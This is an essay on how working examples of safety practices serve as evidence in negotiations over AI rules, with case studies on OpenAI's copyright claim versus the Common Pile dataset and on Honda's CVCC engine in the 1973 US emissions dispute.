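# Feasibility demonstrations as evidence in negotiations over AI safety rules

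## What a feasibility demonstration is and where AI rules are negotiated

A feasibility demonstration is a safety practice that someone has carried out and reported so that others can see it is possible. In AI policy, the practice might be a filter that stops a model from answering dangerous questions, a round of testing before release, or an inspection by outsiders. People usually cite a demonstration to answer a company that has called a proposed rule unworkable.

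In a typical exchange, a legislator drafts a bill requiring developers of the most capable AI models to accept outside review, in which people who do not work for them examine their safety evidence. Companies reply that qualified reviewers hardly exist, that the review would delay products for months, or that foreign rivals would pull ahead. A supporter of the bill then points out that several large developers already let outsiders test their models before release. That would be a fair description of the United States. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements for such testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office. It is less clear how far this helps the supporter, because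 the companies agreed voluntarily, the reviewer is a government office rather than the private auditor a bill might prescribe, and an agreement does not show that testing has taken place.

An existence proof, a term borrowed from mathematics, is an actual instance showing that something is possible at least once. A feasibility demonstration is an existence proof used in policy, and the demonstrator is the company, laboratory, agency or outside group that carries it out. Reporting the result matters as much as achieving it, because negotiators cannot use even an excellent safeguard (a measure that prevents harmful use or behaviour of a model) as evidence if the company running it tells nobody.

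An infeasibility claim is a party's statement that a proposed requirement is impossible, unaffordable or incompatible with staying competitive. The first of these is about technical feasibility, which is whether anyone can carry out the practice with existing means, regardless of cost. The other two are about economic feasibility, which is whether the companies under the rule can bear the cost and stay in business. A single working example can refute the claim that a requirement is impossible, but it does little to refute the claim that it is unaffordable.

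Many opponents of AI rules don't claim that the rules are infeasible. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI bill because it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The governor signed the bill. Three months earlier the White House had told the leader of the Utah Senate that a state bill on advanced models was "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and that bill died. A developer can't use a working example to answer an objection to fifty different rulebooks, or to state regulation as such.

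### Evidence that looks similar

A demonstration of danger shows that a model can do serious harm, or that a safeguard fails. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, asked for such evidence in *The Checklist* (2024), writing that when a test shows a model has crossed a risk threshold, the developer will want "smoking gun" results that can convince third parties. These results make a rule look necessary, but they don't show whether anyone can comply with it.

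A feasibility demonstration has to have worked, whereas a pilot scheme is run to learn how something works and can be worth the money even if the thing fails. The distinction is slightly less clear for state laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote the Utah bill, told a panel in December 2026 that states can test approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A state that does this is testing the rule, and companies provide the feasibility demonstration if they comply and let others see how.

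Bowman defined a safety case as a report giving evidence that a system is safe under some circumstances. Its reader has to decide whether to approve one particular system, while the reader of a feasibility demonstration wants to know whether other developers could adopt a practice. A published safety case can serve both purposes because it also shows that a developer can write one, though even a weak safety case would show that.

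### Why regulators depend on it

Regulators rely on demonstrations because they mostly cannot produce the evidence themselves. A developer knows what its filters cost to run, how many harmless requests they block and how long a round of testing delays a launch. An official drafting a rule knows these things only if a company discloses them, a problem economists call information asymmetry. A company that opposes the rule has an incentive to emphasize its most alarming figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, concedes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that developers have the deepest technical expertise. It argues that they should therefore have real input into the standards, but that the government should write them.

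Industry's own estimates are hard to check from outside. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that he expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state regulation as a whole, so it can't be used to work out the cost of a particular safety duty. If a competitor already performs that duty and is still in business, officials have firmer evidence to weigh against such estimates, although it shows only that one company could bear the cost, not how large the cost was.

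### Where the rules are negotiated in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and secure the models against attack. Because the technology was so new, legislators worded these duties broadly and left the detail to a code of practice, a voluntary document that shows one way to meet them. Officials negotiated the code with companies, academics and civil society groups, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its working group on technical risk mitigation. Evidence of feasibility enters these negotiations while the code is being drafted.

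Outside review was disputed. According to CSIS, industry objected that requiring it went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires it but lets a developer skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate experts. The second exception in effect lets a developer claim that outside review is infeasible. Evidence that other developers have found such experts would therefore still matter after the drafting is over, whenever a company tries to use that exception.

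American states negotiate AI rules through ordinary bills, and evidence enters through committee hearings, bargaining over amendments and appeals to the governor. It can also enter more slowly, through commissioned reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024 and then commissioned an expert report on policy for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. The report appeared in June 2025, before the legislature finished a milder successor to the bill. California, New York and Illinois have now enacted laws that require a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Of the three states, only Illinois kept outside review. California's legislators added it to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and New York's removed it after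 fierce opposition.

CSIS concluded that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This may be because legislators are more willing to require what they have seen companies do, as believers in feasibility demonstrations would hope. Or it may be because companies oppose any duty that would require them to do something new, in which case existing practice has set the upper limit on what passes.

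The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored in the House by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026), it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees. Outsiders had their first opportunity to offer evidence before the bill was introduced. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the initial draft. They would have a second opportunity if the bill became law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes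 a draft rule and anyone may respond.

The bill would require large developers to incorporate "widely-accepted" best practices into their frameworks. That requirement wouldn't cover a practice that one company has pioneered and that is not yet widely accepted, though the Under Secretary's minimum requirements might. ARI proposes a rule that would give pioneers more influence: "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it". Under its plan, a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the regulator to raise the requirement for everyone at the next review.

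Democrats won both chambers in November, and bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The executive branch is also pressuring the states directly. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

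The White House also has a voluntary instrument, an accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It creates no legal duty. It has four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Evidence enters at those meetings, where the companies negotiating the standards are also the ones likely to present demonstrations.

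Technical standard-setting is the least visible venue. At international and European standards bodies, committees of experts draft the standards and give practical experience a lot of weight. Many of these experts work for the companies concerned. In the United States, the work falls largely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes one proposal for a NIST-led process to test and verify models and another for NIST standards on the secure use of AI agents.

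CSIS found that largely the same companies, and some of the same academics, gave input on every framework it compared. Bengio, for example, supported S.B. 1047 before working on the European code. Because of this overlap, a practice that negotiators accept in one venue spreads quickly to others, and the same duty appearing in five texts does not amount to five independent findings that companies can meet it.

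### How people in AI have stated the strategy

The idea that a developer's conduct could make regulation easier dates back at least to the first frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic called its version a responsible scaling policy. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had been refining and promoting such policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that they would provide information about existing practices that could "inform or justify regulation" and would build up the procedures and experience that many forms of regulation need. He did not think they could replace regulation, because not every company would adopt a policy and nobody would oversee them adequately. He also said he was not an expert on the politics and was relying partly on the impressions of people who were.

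One reader commented on the post that such policies support regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The reader argued that Anthropic and others would lobby governments to enforce a risk framework of their own making, giving the public a perception of safety rather than actual safety. The reader objects to who chose the practice and does not dispute that it is feasible. A company demonstrating a practice can hardly avoid this objection, since companies demonstrate what they have chosen to do.

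Bowman put the strategy most directly in 2024, writing about a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since rewritten. In a piece he presented as his own view and not a company commitment, he said that by staying at or near the frontier while being demonstrably safe, Anthropic could "defuse worries that this level of safety is impossible or commercially impractical to achieve." This would answer both the technical and the commercial claims of infeasibility, but only if the company stays near the frontier. A laboratory far behind its competitors could show that a safeguard works, but not that a company can afford it and still compete.

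He also saw that the written policy had to be good evidence. Commitments that are too vague, he noted, "work poorly as a demonstration to others". He proposed the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for his scepticism about catastrophic risk. If another frontier developer adopted a copy of the policy and put someone in charge who thought the safety concerns were mostly nonsense, a well-written policy should still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure to do so obvious. This demanding test is useful here because a law also binds sceptics.

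Holden Karnofsky worked with the evaluation group METR on the original idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In February 2026, he said that one of the original goals was to test practices that could feed into policy. Governments would find it easier, politically and practically, to require a measure that many major developers had already adopted or agreed was important, whereas Bowman's version needs only one developer. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practice would become the minimum standard for regulation if political will was strong, and he accepted that it might be the best anyone could get if political will was weak.

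### The argument in six premises

Getting from "a developer has done this" to "the law may demand it" takes more steps than these short statements suggest. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. Someone has carried out the practice at least once.
2. The others whom the rule would bind can do it at acceptable cost.
3. Negotiators can trust the report of it.
4. The risk warrants it.
5. The practice reduces that risk.
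6. It will still do so for the systems that the rule will govern.

Conclusion: the rule may require the practice.

A feasibility demonstration supplies the first premise and some evidence for the second. How much evidence depends on whom the rule binds, which drafters can adjust. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would apply continuing assessment by licensed outside verifiers only to developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development. Because that group is so small and rich, one member's experience is decent evidence about the rest, though it would be poor evidence about a start-up.

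The third premise concerns the demonstrator, who often writes the report, chooses what to measure and stands to gain if negotiators believe it.

The fourth and fifth premises concern whether companies should have to do something, rather than whether they can. A practice can be inexpensive and proven feasible yet have no benefit. The FRONTIER Act's drafters define an acceptable level of mitigation as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and evidence of feasibility cannot settle that comparison. The fifth premise needs evidence that the practice is effective, because a filter may run smoothly on every request and still miss the few it is meant to catch.

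The sixth premise is a particular problem in AI because the systems change faster than the law. In his own plan, for example, Bowman expected that adequate safeguards for broadly superhuman models, if they ever existed, would probably come from safety research that AI systems had accelerated. Nobody could have demonstrated those safeguards in 2024, and a demonstration on that year's models would provide little evidence about them.

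The conclusion uses "may" because the six premises remove objections to a requirement but don't show that it is the best choice. Another measure might achieve the same result at lower cost, or the body writing the rule might lack the legal power to impose it. Legislators can also sometimes act before the first premise is established. A technology-forcing rule requires a result that current products do not yet achieve, and its writers are betting that someone will demonstrate that result after the deadline has been set.

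## Answering the claim that something cannot be done

The first premise, that someone has carried out the practice at least once, matters most when a party has denied it. "No developer can do this" is a claim about every developer and every method, including methods nobody has tried. Making that claim is risky because an opponent can refute it by finding one developer that has succeeded.

The party that made the claim can usually fall back on a narrower one. A company may say that outside review is impossible and then be shown a developer that arranged it. The company can reply that a smaller firm would not find reviewers, that reviewers who managed one model could not manage fifty, or that most companies could not afford the review. The example contradicts none of these replies, but they all concede that some developers can arrange outside review. American car makers made similar arguments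 in disputes over emission limits in the 1970s.

The burden of proof changes each time the company retreats to a narrower claim. A claim that no one can do something requires a reason that covers every possible method, and such reasons are rare outside physics and mathematics. Once a counterexample exists, the company has to identify a relevant difference between the demonstrator and itself. A single struggling firm is enough to show that not everyone can do it, but the drafter can then exempt firms of that kind and keep the rule for the rest. "Not at this scale" is a prediction about something neither side has observed. The best evidence would be a series of results at increasing scales, which would show whether the difficulty grows.

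When a company objects that a safety measure would cost too much, and only the company has the figures, it seems fair to expect it to disclose them and to give the objection less weight if it refuses.

A demonstration refutes a claim of impossibility only if it achieves the thing that was called impossible. Teams with limited money will often demonstrate something easier, and then both sides can be right and believe they have won.

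The absence of an example doesn't prove that a practice is impossible. Perhaps nobody has tried it, or somebody succeeded and kept quiet. The absence counts for more when people have tried hard to produce an example. If several rich companies have worked on a problem for years and published their failures, that is decent evidence that the problem is hard. A negotiator can learn very little from the lack of an example if the only organisations with enough money to produce one would rather not adopt the practice.

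The dispute over AI training data is a good example because a leading developer called something "impossible" in writing, and researchers later published an attempt at something close to it. The dispute concerns lawful sourcing, meaning whether developers have permission to use the text they train on, rather than safety.

### OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It asked about the use of copyrighted works in training and the options for building models without them. OpenAI (2024) replied in a submission dated 5 December 2023 that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

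The company's reason was that almost everything people write or create is now under copyright. Its examples ranged from photographs and blogs to government documents, bits of code and messages on internet forums. The only alternative it described was using public-domain books and drawings more than a century old, which it said might make "an interesting experiment" but would not produce systems that meet the needs of today's citizens.

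The exact wording matters because copyrighted material can be used with permission. A blogger who lets anyone reuse her posts under an open licence still owns the copyright in them. OpenAI told the committee that it licensed some of its data from third parties, and that data is copyrighted too. Read literally, the claim is close to a truism, and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise states that the data for a general-purpose model "will inevitably include copyright works".

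Authors and publishers disputed the claim that developers could not manage without works whose owners had never agreed to their use. OpenAI had made a weaker claim, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean this, because the committee had asked about alternatives and OpenAI's answer did not mention openly licensed text.

### The Common Pile

In June 2025, researchers from several universities, the AI company Hugging Face and non-profits including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI released the Common Pile, a dataset of about eight terabytes of text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) concluded that it was "indeed possible" to train "performant language models" using only public-domain and openly licensed text.

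They counted a licence as open if it lets anyone access, use, change and share the work for any purpose. This includes Creative Commons licences that require only attribution, and excludes those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The text comes from 30 sources. Software code makes up nearly two thirds of it by volume, followed by government and legal documents, including the proceedings of the House of Lords. The rest includes scientific papers, wikis, forum discussions, old books, textbooks and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

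People sometimes repost others' work under licences they had no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering, so a label saying that a text is free to reuse may be wrong. To limit this problem, they used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, and so left out some well-known collections. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of the web for Creative Commons markers, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept only the sites where everything was under such a licence. They also avoided text generated by language models trained on unlicensed work. For most of the code, however, they relied on licence detection by the makers of an earlier dataset.

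The researchers first compared seven datasets by training an otherwise identical small model on 28 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each. Only the data differed, so it probably explains most of the difference in scores. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three earlier collections of mostly open text on every benchmark. But the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model came first on ARC and MMLU, which test scientific and academic knowledge, but did significantly worse than the FineWeb model on three tests of everyday common sense. One likely reason is that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sport.

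They then trained two models of a more realistic size, both called Comma and each with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. One trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The researchers compared each with models of the same size and training length that other groups had built from unlicensed text.

The one-trillion-token model beat its rivals, including Meta's first Llama model and MPT-7B, on more than half of 11 benchmarks. It was well ahead on writing code and behind on two of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, OLMo and DeepSeekLLM. Kandpal and colleagues thought it could have done better, because they had reused the data mixture from the one-trillion-token model and repeated some sources up to 16 times.

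These competing models were all from 2023 and 2024. For reference, the researchers added Qwen3 8B, a newer model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens. It beat Comma on most benchmarks.

### What the result refuted

Comma does not refute OpenAI's claim, which was about the leading models of December 2023. A seven-billion-parameter Llama was not one of them, since OpenAI's own GPT-4 was already in use. The claim also covered systems that learn from images, while Comma learned from text, most of it English. And much of Comma's training text is copyrighted, though the owners have given permission, so Comma is not a counterexample if the claim is read literally.

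Comma did refute a weaker claim, which was reasonable in 2024, that openly licensed text was too scarce or too poor to produce a competent language model. Earlier efforts seemed to support this claim. The Open License Corpus, for example, was about a ninth of the size of the Common Pile and still included some conversations without an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues knew of no previous model of Comma's size and training length that had used only openly licensed data. At least for models of this size, the reason was that nobody had yet assembled enough of the right text, not that it was impossible.

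The Common Pile also shows that developers who avoid unlicensed copyrighted work have more to train on than OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had listed forum posts, code and government documents as things that copyright covers, then said a developer would be left with century-old books and drawings. The Common Pile has plenty of forum posts, code and government documents, because forum users and programmers had released their work under open licences and American law puts the federal government's own writing in the public domain.

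A large gap remains between Comma and the leading models, which supporters can attribute to money. Kandpal and colleagues attribute Qwen3's lead to its far larger training budget and say that a model with 18 or 36 times Comma's budget cannot be reliably compared with it. An academic group cannot afford training on that scale, and the companies that can afford it have not published an attempt with openly licensed text. On this view, nobody has tested the claim about leading models.

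This reply is fair, but I think it is incomplete, because the FineWeb comparison held the budget constant and the unlicensed text still did better on most tests. Quantity is also a problem. If some sources needed 16 passes to fill two trillion tokens, they would need nearly 300 to fill 36 trillion with the same mixture. The researchers say that progress depends on collecting much more openly licensed text. So "not at this scale" remains a serious objection to relying on open licences alone.

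A developer with money could also license material that the open sources lack. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights, told the same Lords committee two years after OpenAI's submission that there was "no technical limitation to licensing", and blamed a lack of will (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). He said AI companies had made at least 30 very large deals with rights holders before 2025.

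He also gave an example of the price objection, saying that investors had turned down companies that licensed their data because they would have to compete with companies that did not. He mentioned that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each, and at that rate a million books would cost $5 billion. Kandpal and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that paying the people who wrote training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Comma has no bearing on the price objection, because its makers used text that was free.

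### Objections about wrongly licensed text

A sceptic can also question whether Comma meets its description. Kandpal and colleagues concede that some wrongly licensed text may well have escaped their checks. A public-domain government report can quote a copyrighted book, and owners can change their licences after someone has collected the work.

 

Strictly, a single unlicensed page in the dataset would mean that nobody has yet trained a model on openly licensed text alone. For policy, it matters more whether removing the unlicensed pages would make the model noticeably worse, and if there are few of them, it almost certainly would not. A large licensing error in the dataset's code would be more damaging, because code makes up much of the dataset and someone else did the licence detection.

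Attribution is a harder problem. Many open licences let people reuse a work only if they credit the author, and Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, told the British government that attribution was a core principle of its licences. Crediting authors is easy when passing on a dataset, but Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a dependable way to trace a model's answer to its source texts. They also accept that an author who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought about AI training. A lawyer could therefore argue that Comma shows a model can learn from openly licensed text, but not that its users can comply with every licence.

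### What negotiators made of it

When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee returned to copyright in late 2025, the industry had mostly changed its argument. According to the committee's report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), technology witnesses generally disputed whether training involves the kind of copying that the law regulates. Google's Roxanne Carter said developers should be free to train on freely available web material without a licence. Her claim is about what the law should require, so a working example cannot refute it.

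Other witnesses made narrower claims about feasibility. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said that start-ups would fail without access to data, which amounts to saying "not everyone can". Antony Walker of the trade body techUK argued that if Britain made developers disclose how they built their models and the United States did not, developers' lawyers would tell them to train in the United States. Neither witness was from OpenAI, so their testimony doesn't show that OpenAI retreated from its 2023 claim, and nothing connects the shift to narrower claims to the Common Pile.

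The committee did use existence proofs of its own about transparency. One member, Viscount Colville, said developers had repeatedly told the committee that recording the web address of everything they train on would be too expensive. Newton-Rex answered that developers keep such records anyway, and that OpenAI had published a list of the top 1,000 web domains behind GPT-2, an early model. The example is awkward for the industry because it comes from one of its leading companies, although OpenAI trained GPT-2 on only eight million documents.

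Two later projects, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus and the Allen Institute's OLMo models, are better evidence of what can be done at scale. Both have made details of their training data public. The Lords committee concluded from them that developers can build "competitive models" while leaving their data open to scrutiny, though it did not say what the models were competitive with. It recommended a legal duty of transparency.

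Neither project extends the Common Pile's result. Apertus's training data comes from public websites that had not opted out, which is different from having given permission. OLMo's training data includes a large amount of text from web crawls. The committee itself noted that both datasets probably contain many copyrighted works.

The Common Pile played little visible part in any of this. Newton-Rex, who had good reason to cite it, talked instead about the Pile, an older EleutherAI dataset that included pirated books. A UK Government report mentions the Common Pile among combined datasets that "claim to be fully openly licensed", in a passage headed "Unlicensed data sets". In the same report, ministers dropped their earlier preference for letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opt out. They cited the strength of feeling in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and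 the pace of change in AI and abroad. Those reasons are no evidence that the Common Pile affected British policy.

It had even less opportunity in Brussels, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which has a chapter on copyright, was almost finished when the dataset came out. The code was published about five weeks later, in July 2025.

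## Possible for one producer, possible for an industry

The second premise is that the other producers a rule would bind can adopt the practice at acceptable cost. A single success is weak evidence for this, because the firm that succeeded may have better engineers, a simpler product or fewer customers to supply. American officials had to weigh such a success in early 1973. Honda, then a small car maker, had met a pollution limit that Detroit's car makers said they could not meet in time. The officials still gave the whole industry an extra year.

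### The limits for 1975

On 31 December 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars, from the 1975 model year, emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated this into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

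Congress meant this rule to force the development of new technology. Earlier laws had tied the limits to existing technology, and progress had been slow. In 1967 the health secretary complained that the state of the art meandered until regulation "took it by the hand and gave it a good pull".

Congress also allowed for the possibility that it had asked too much. A car maker could apply for a one-year suspension, which the EPA could grant only if it found that:

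1. the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
2. the makers had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
3. the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough; and
4. neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information had indicated that it was available.

Under the third condition, a company that made an infeasibility claim had to prove it.

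Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) applied in March and April 1972. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, had 60 days to decide. He received data on 500 test vehicles, most of them using some form of catalytic converter, a device that burns off exhaust pollutants as they pass over a chemically active coating. Only one car, a Chrysler, had met both limits. It had not run 50,000 miles, and it passed only if one ignored some high readings that the EPA blamed on engine faults.

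Ruckelshaus refused all five applications on 12 May 1972. He predicted that the makers could probably comply by 1975 if they kept improving their converters. In his view, a company had not shown that the technology was unavailable if he could reasonably predict that it would be ready.

### Who had to prove what

International Harvester and the three big Detroit companies appealed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* in February 1973. Judge Leventhal wrote the main opinion.

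The court rejected GM's argument that "available" had to mean available in 1972. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, and their own engineers admitted that they could keep improving a design during that time. The EPA could therefore count technology that was likely to be ready, but Leventhal wrote that one must "distinguish between prediction and prophecy", so the agency had to be able to defend its forecast.

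The court then divided the burden of proof according to which side had the relevant knowledge. The companies had to produce evidence first, because they held the data on their own cars. They met that burden by showing that no car had stayed within the limits for 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus had only a forecast to set against those tests, so he had to show that his forecasting method was reliable.

The EPA estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles, by which time the engine has settled down, by a deterioration factor. The result depended heavily on that factor. For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA used 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age, and it never explained why they would. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car emitting 0.30 grams at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, but would emit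 0.75 grams with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit.

The EPA's forecast for GM was weaker still. GM had concentrated on a different type of catalyst from the one the agency thought best, so the agency took emissions from a GM engine with no converter and calculated how much a converter tested mainly on Fords would reduce them. The court pointed out that the forecast for all three companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

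Leventhal imagined the EPA replying that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle of the electric light. "But we do not yet have one that has worked", he answered. He also asked how many engine types the predictions would hold for, and whether it mattered that the test cars were experimental and driven under tightly controlled conditions. These questions are about the second premise, and one working example would not have answered them.

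### The cost of being wrong

An EPA official, George Allen, had argued that wrongly refusing the suspension was safer than wrongly granting it. The agency could still relax the limits if nobody could meet them in 1975, but it could not recover the lost year if it suspended them and the technology turned out to be ready.

The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view. The Academy had estimated that a one-year delay would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. A strict limit could even increase pollution, since drivers who disliked the new cars might keep their old, dirtier ones.

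A wrong refusal could do more damage. The judges thought the EPA would probably relax the limits at the last minute to whatever the slowest of the big three carmakers could manage. They did not believe it would ever use its power to shut down an industry on which, by one senator's estimate, about one American job in seven depended. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM, and would by then have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse. It would have had to sell them against GM cars that had escaped the requirement, and the court saw no remedy for this. A company that demonstrates a practice and invests in it early takes the same risk whenever regulators might later relax the rule.

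The court thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one. It therefore required the makers to show that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable, rather than nearly certain to be. But the court did not order a suspension, because Ruckelshaus had made no findings on good faith and had not considered the public interest separately. It gave him 60 days to decide again and suggested that he could combine a suspension with temporary limits stricter than those for 1974.

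The ruling also addressed how many producers have to succeed. The judges accepted that buyers could put up with fewer models and engines if the available technology could meet the general demand for new cars. But Ruckelshaus had to explain how he estimated this "basic demand" and consider whether the factories could switch over in time to supply it.

International Harvester made light trucks and similar vehicles for hauling and towing, and even the EPA's own method did not predict that they would pass. When the company objected, the EPA replied that buyers could get enough new cars from other companies. The court held that Congress had meant the limits for passenger cars, and it took every company's light trucks out of the rule. Exempting International Harvester alone would have let it undercut competitors who had paid for catalysts. A drafter who wants to exempt a firm that can't comply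 may face the same problem, and exempting a type of product distorts competition less than exempting a named company.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not with how the court reached it. He said he did not know enough about deterioration factors to judge them, and he would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its method before making its decision.

### Honda's engine

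Honda had built a car that met the 1975 requirements by the time the court ruled. According to Honda's *Introducing the CVCC*, the company sent three cars to the EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for tests between 7 and 14 December 1972. One of them, which had already run 50,000 miles, became the first car to pass. The court heard oral argument on 18 December, but it was reviewing a decision from May, so these tests were not part of the evidence behind that decision.

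Honda's engineers had looked for a way to burn fuel more completely inside the engine, so that the exhaust would not need a converter. A lean mixture, with a lot of air and little fuel, burns more cleanly than a rich one but is hard to burn steadily. Their engine, the CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion), used a small amount of rich mixture to light a large amount of lean mixture.

*Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), a study for the US Department of Transportation, explains how the engine worked. Each cylinder had a small extra chamber around the spark plug, with its own intake valve. The carburettor sent a rich mixture of about four parts air to one part fuel into this chamber, and a lean mixture of about 20 to one into the main cylinder. The rich mixture made up about 5% of the total. The spark lit it easily, and its flame then lit the lean mixture,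 which burned slowly as the piston moved down. The slow burn kept peak temperatures low, which limited nitrogen oxides, and gave the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide more time to burn up.

The demonstration had obvious limits. Honda had no car big enough for the engine, so it put it in the bodies of small Nissans and added sandbags for weight. Detroit's engineers objected that the CVCC would use too much fuel, produce too little power, cost too much to adopt and perhaps not work in a big V-8 engine. Abernathy and Ronan write that tests by the EPA, Honda and others disproved these objections.

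Honda answered the objection about size by converting American cars, first a small Chevrolet Vega and then a standard-sized Chevrolet. According to Curbside Classic, a website for car enthusiasts, Honda bought an Impala, flew it to Japan, rebuilt its V-8 and flew it back for the EPA to test. Ruckelshaus reviewed the early evidence in his April 1973 decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' hearings volume *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). He wrote that every Honda the EPA had tested met the 1975 limits "with ease". The results for larger cars were encouraging, but the EPA had not yet verified all of them.

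Honda had built only 233,000 passenger cars in 1969, while Ruckelshaus expected Americans to buy at least ten million in the 1975 model year. At a hearing in March 1973, officials asked whether Honda could supply engines to a company like GM. Tasku Date, one of the CVCC's engineers, later recalled that "we had our hands full just taking care of Honda's business". Honda was willing to license the design, and Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu eventually signed agreements. But Ruckelshaus concluded that the other makers would need well over five years to convert their production equipment, even if they started that day.

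### Other companies that came close

Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, also met the limits. It used a rotary engine, which consumed 15% to 17% more fuel than a conventional one. By Honda's account, Honda and Toyo Kogyo were the only makers to tell the March hearing that they could comply.

GM told the hearing that it could not yet do so, but its test data were much better than the year before. Of the six cars in its latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two more almost did. A committee of the National Academies thought it "highly probable" that most manufacturers could produce cars that passed the certification test, subject to some conditions. The committee reported that one group of large Fords emitted 0.40 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.6 grams of carbon monoxide at 36,000 miles, within both limits. Another group of Fords emitted 0.73 and 5.2 grams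 at the same mileage.

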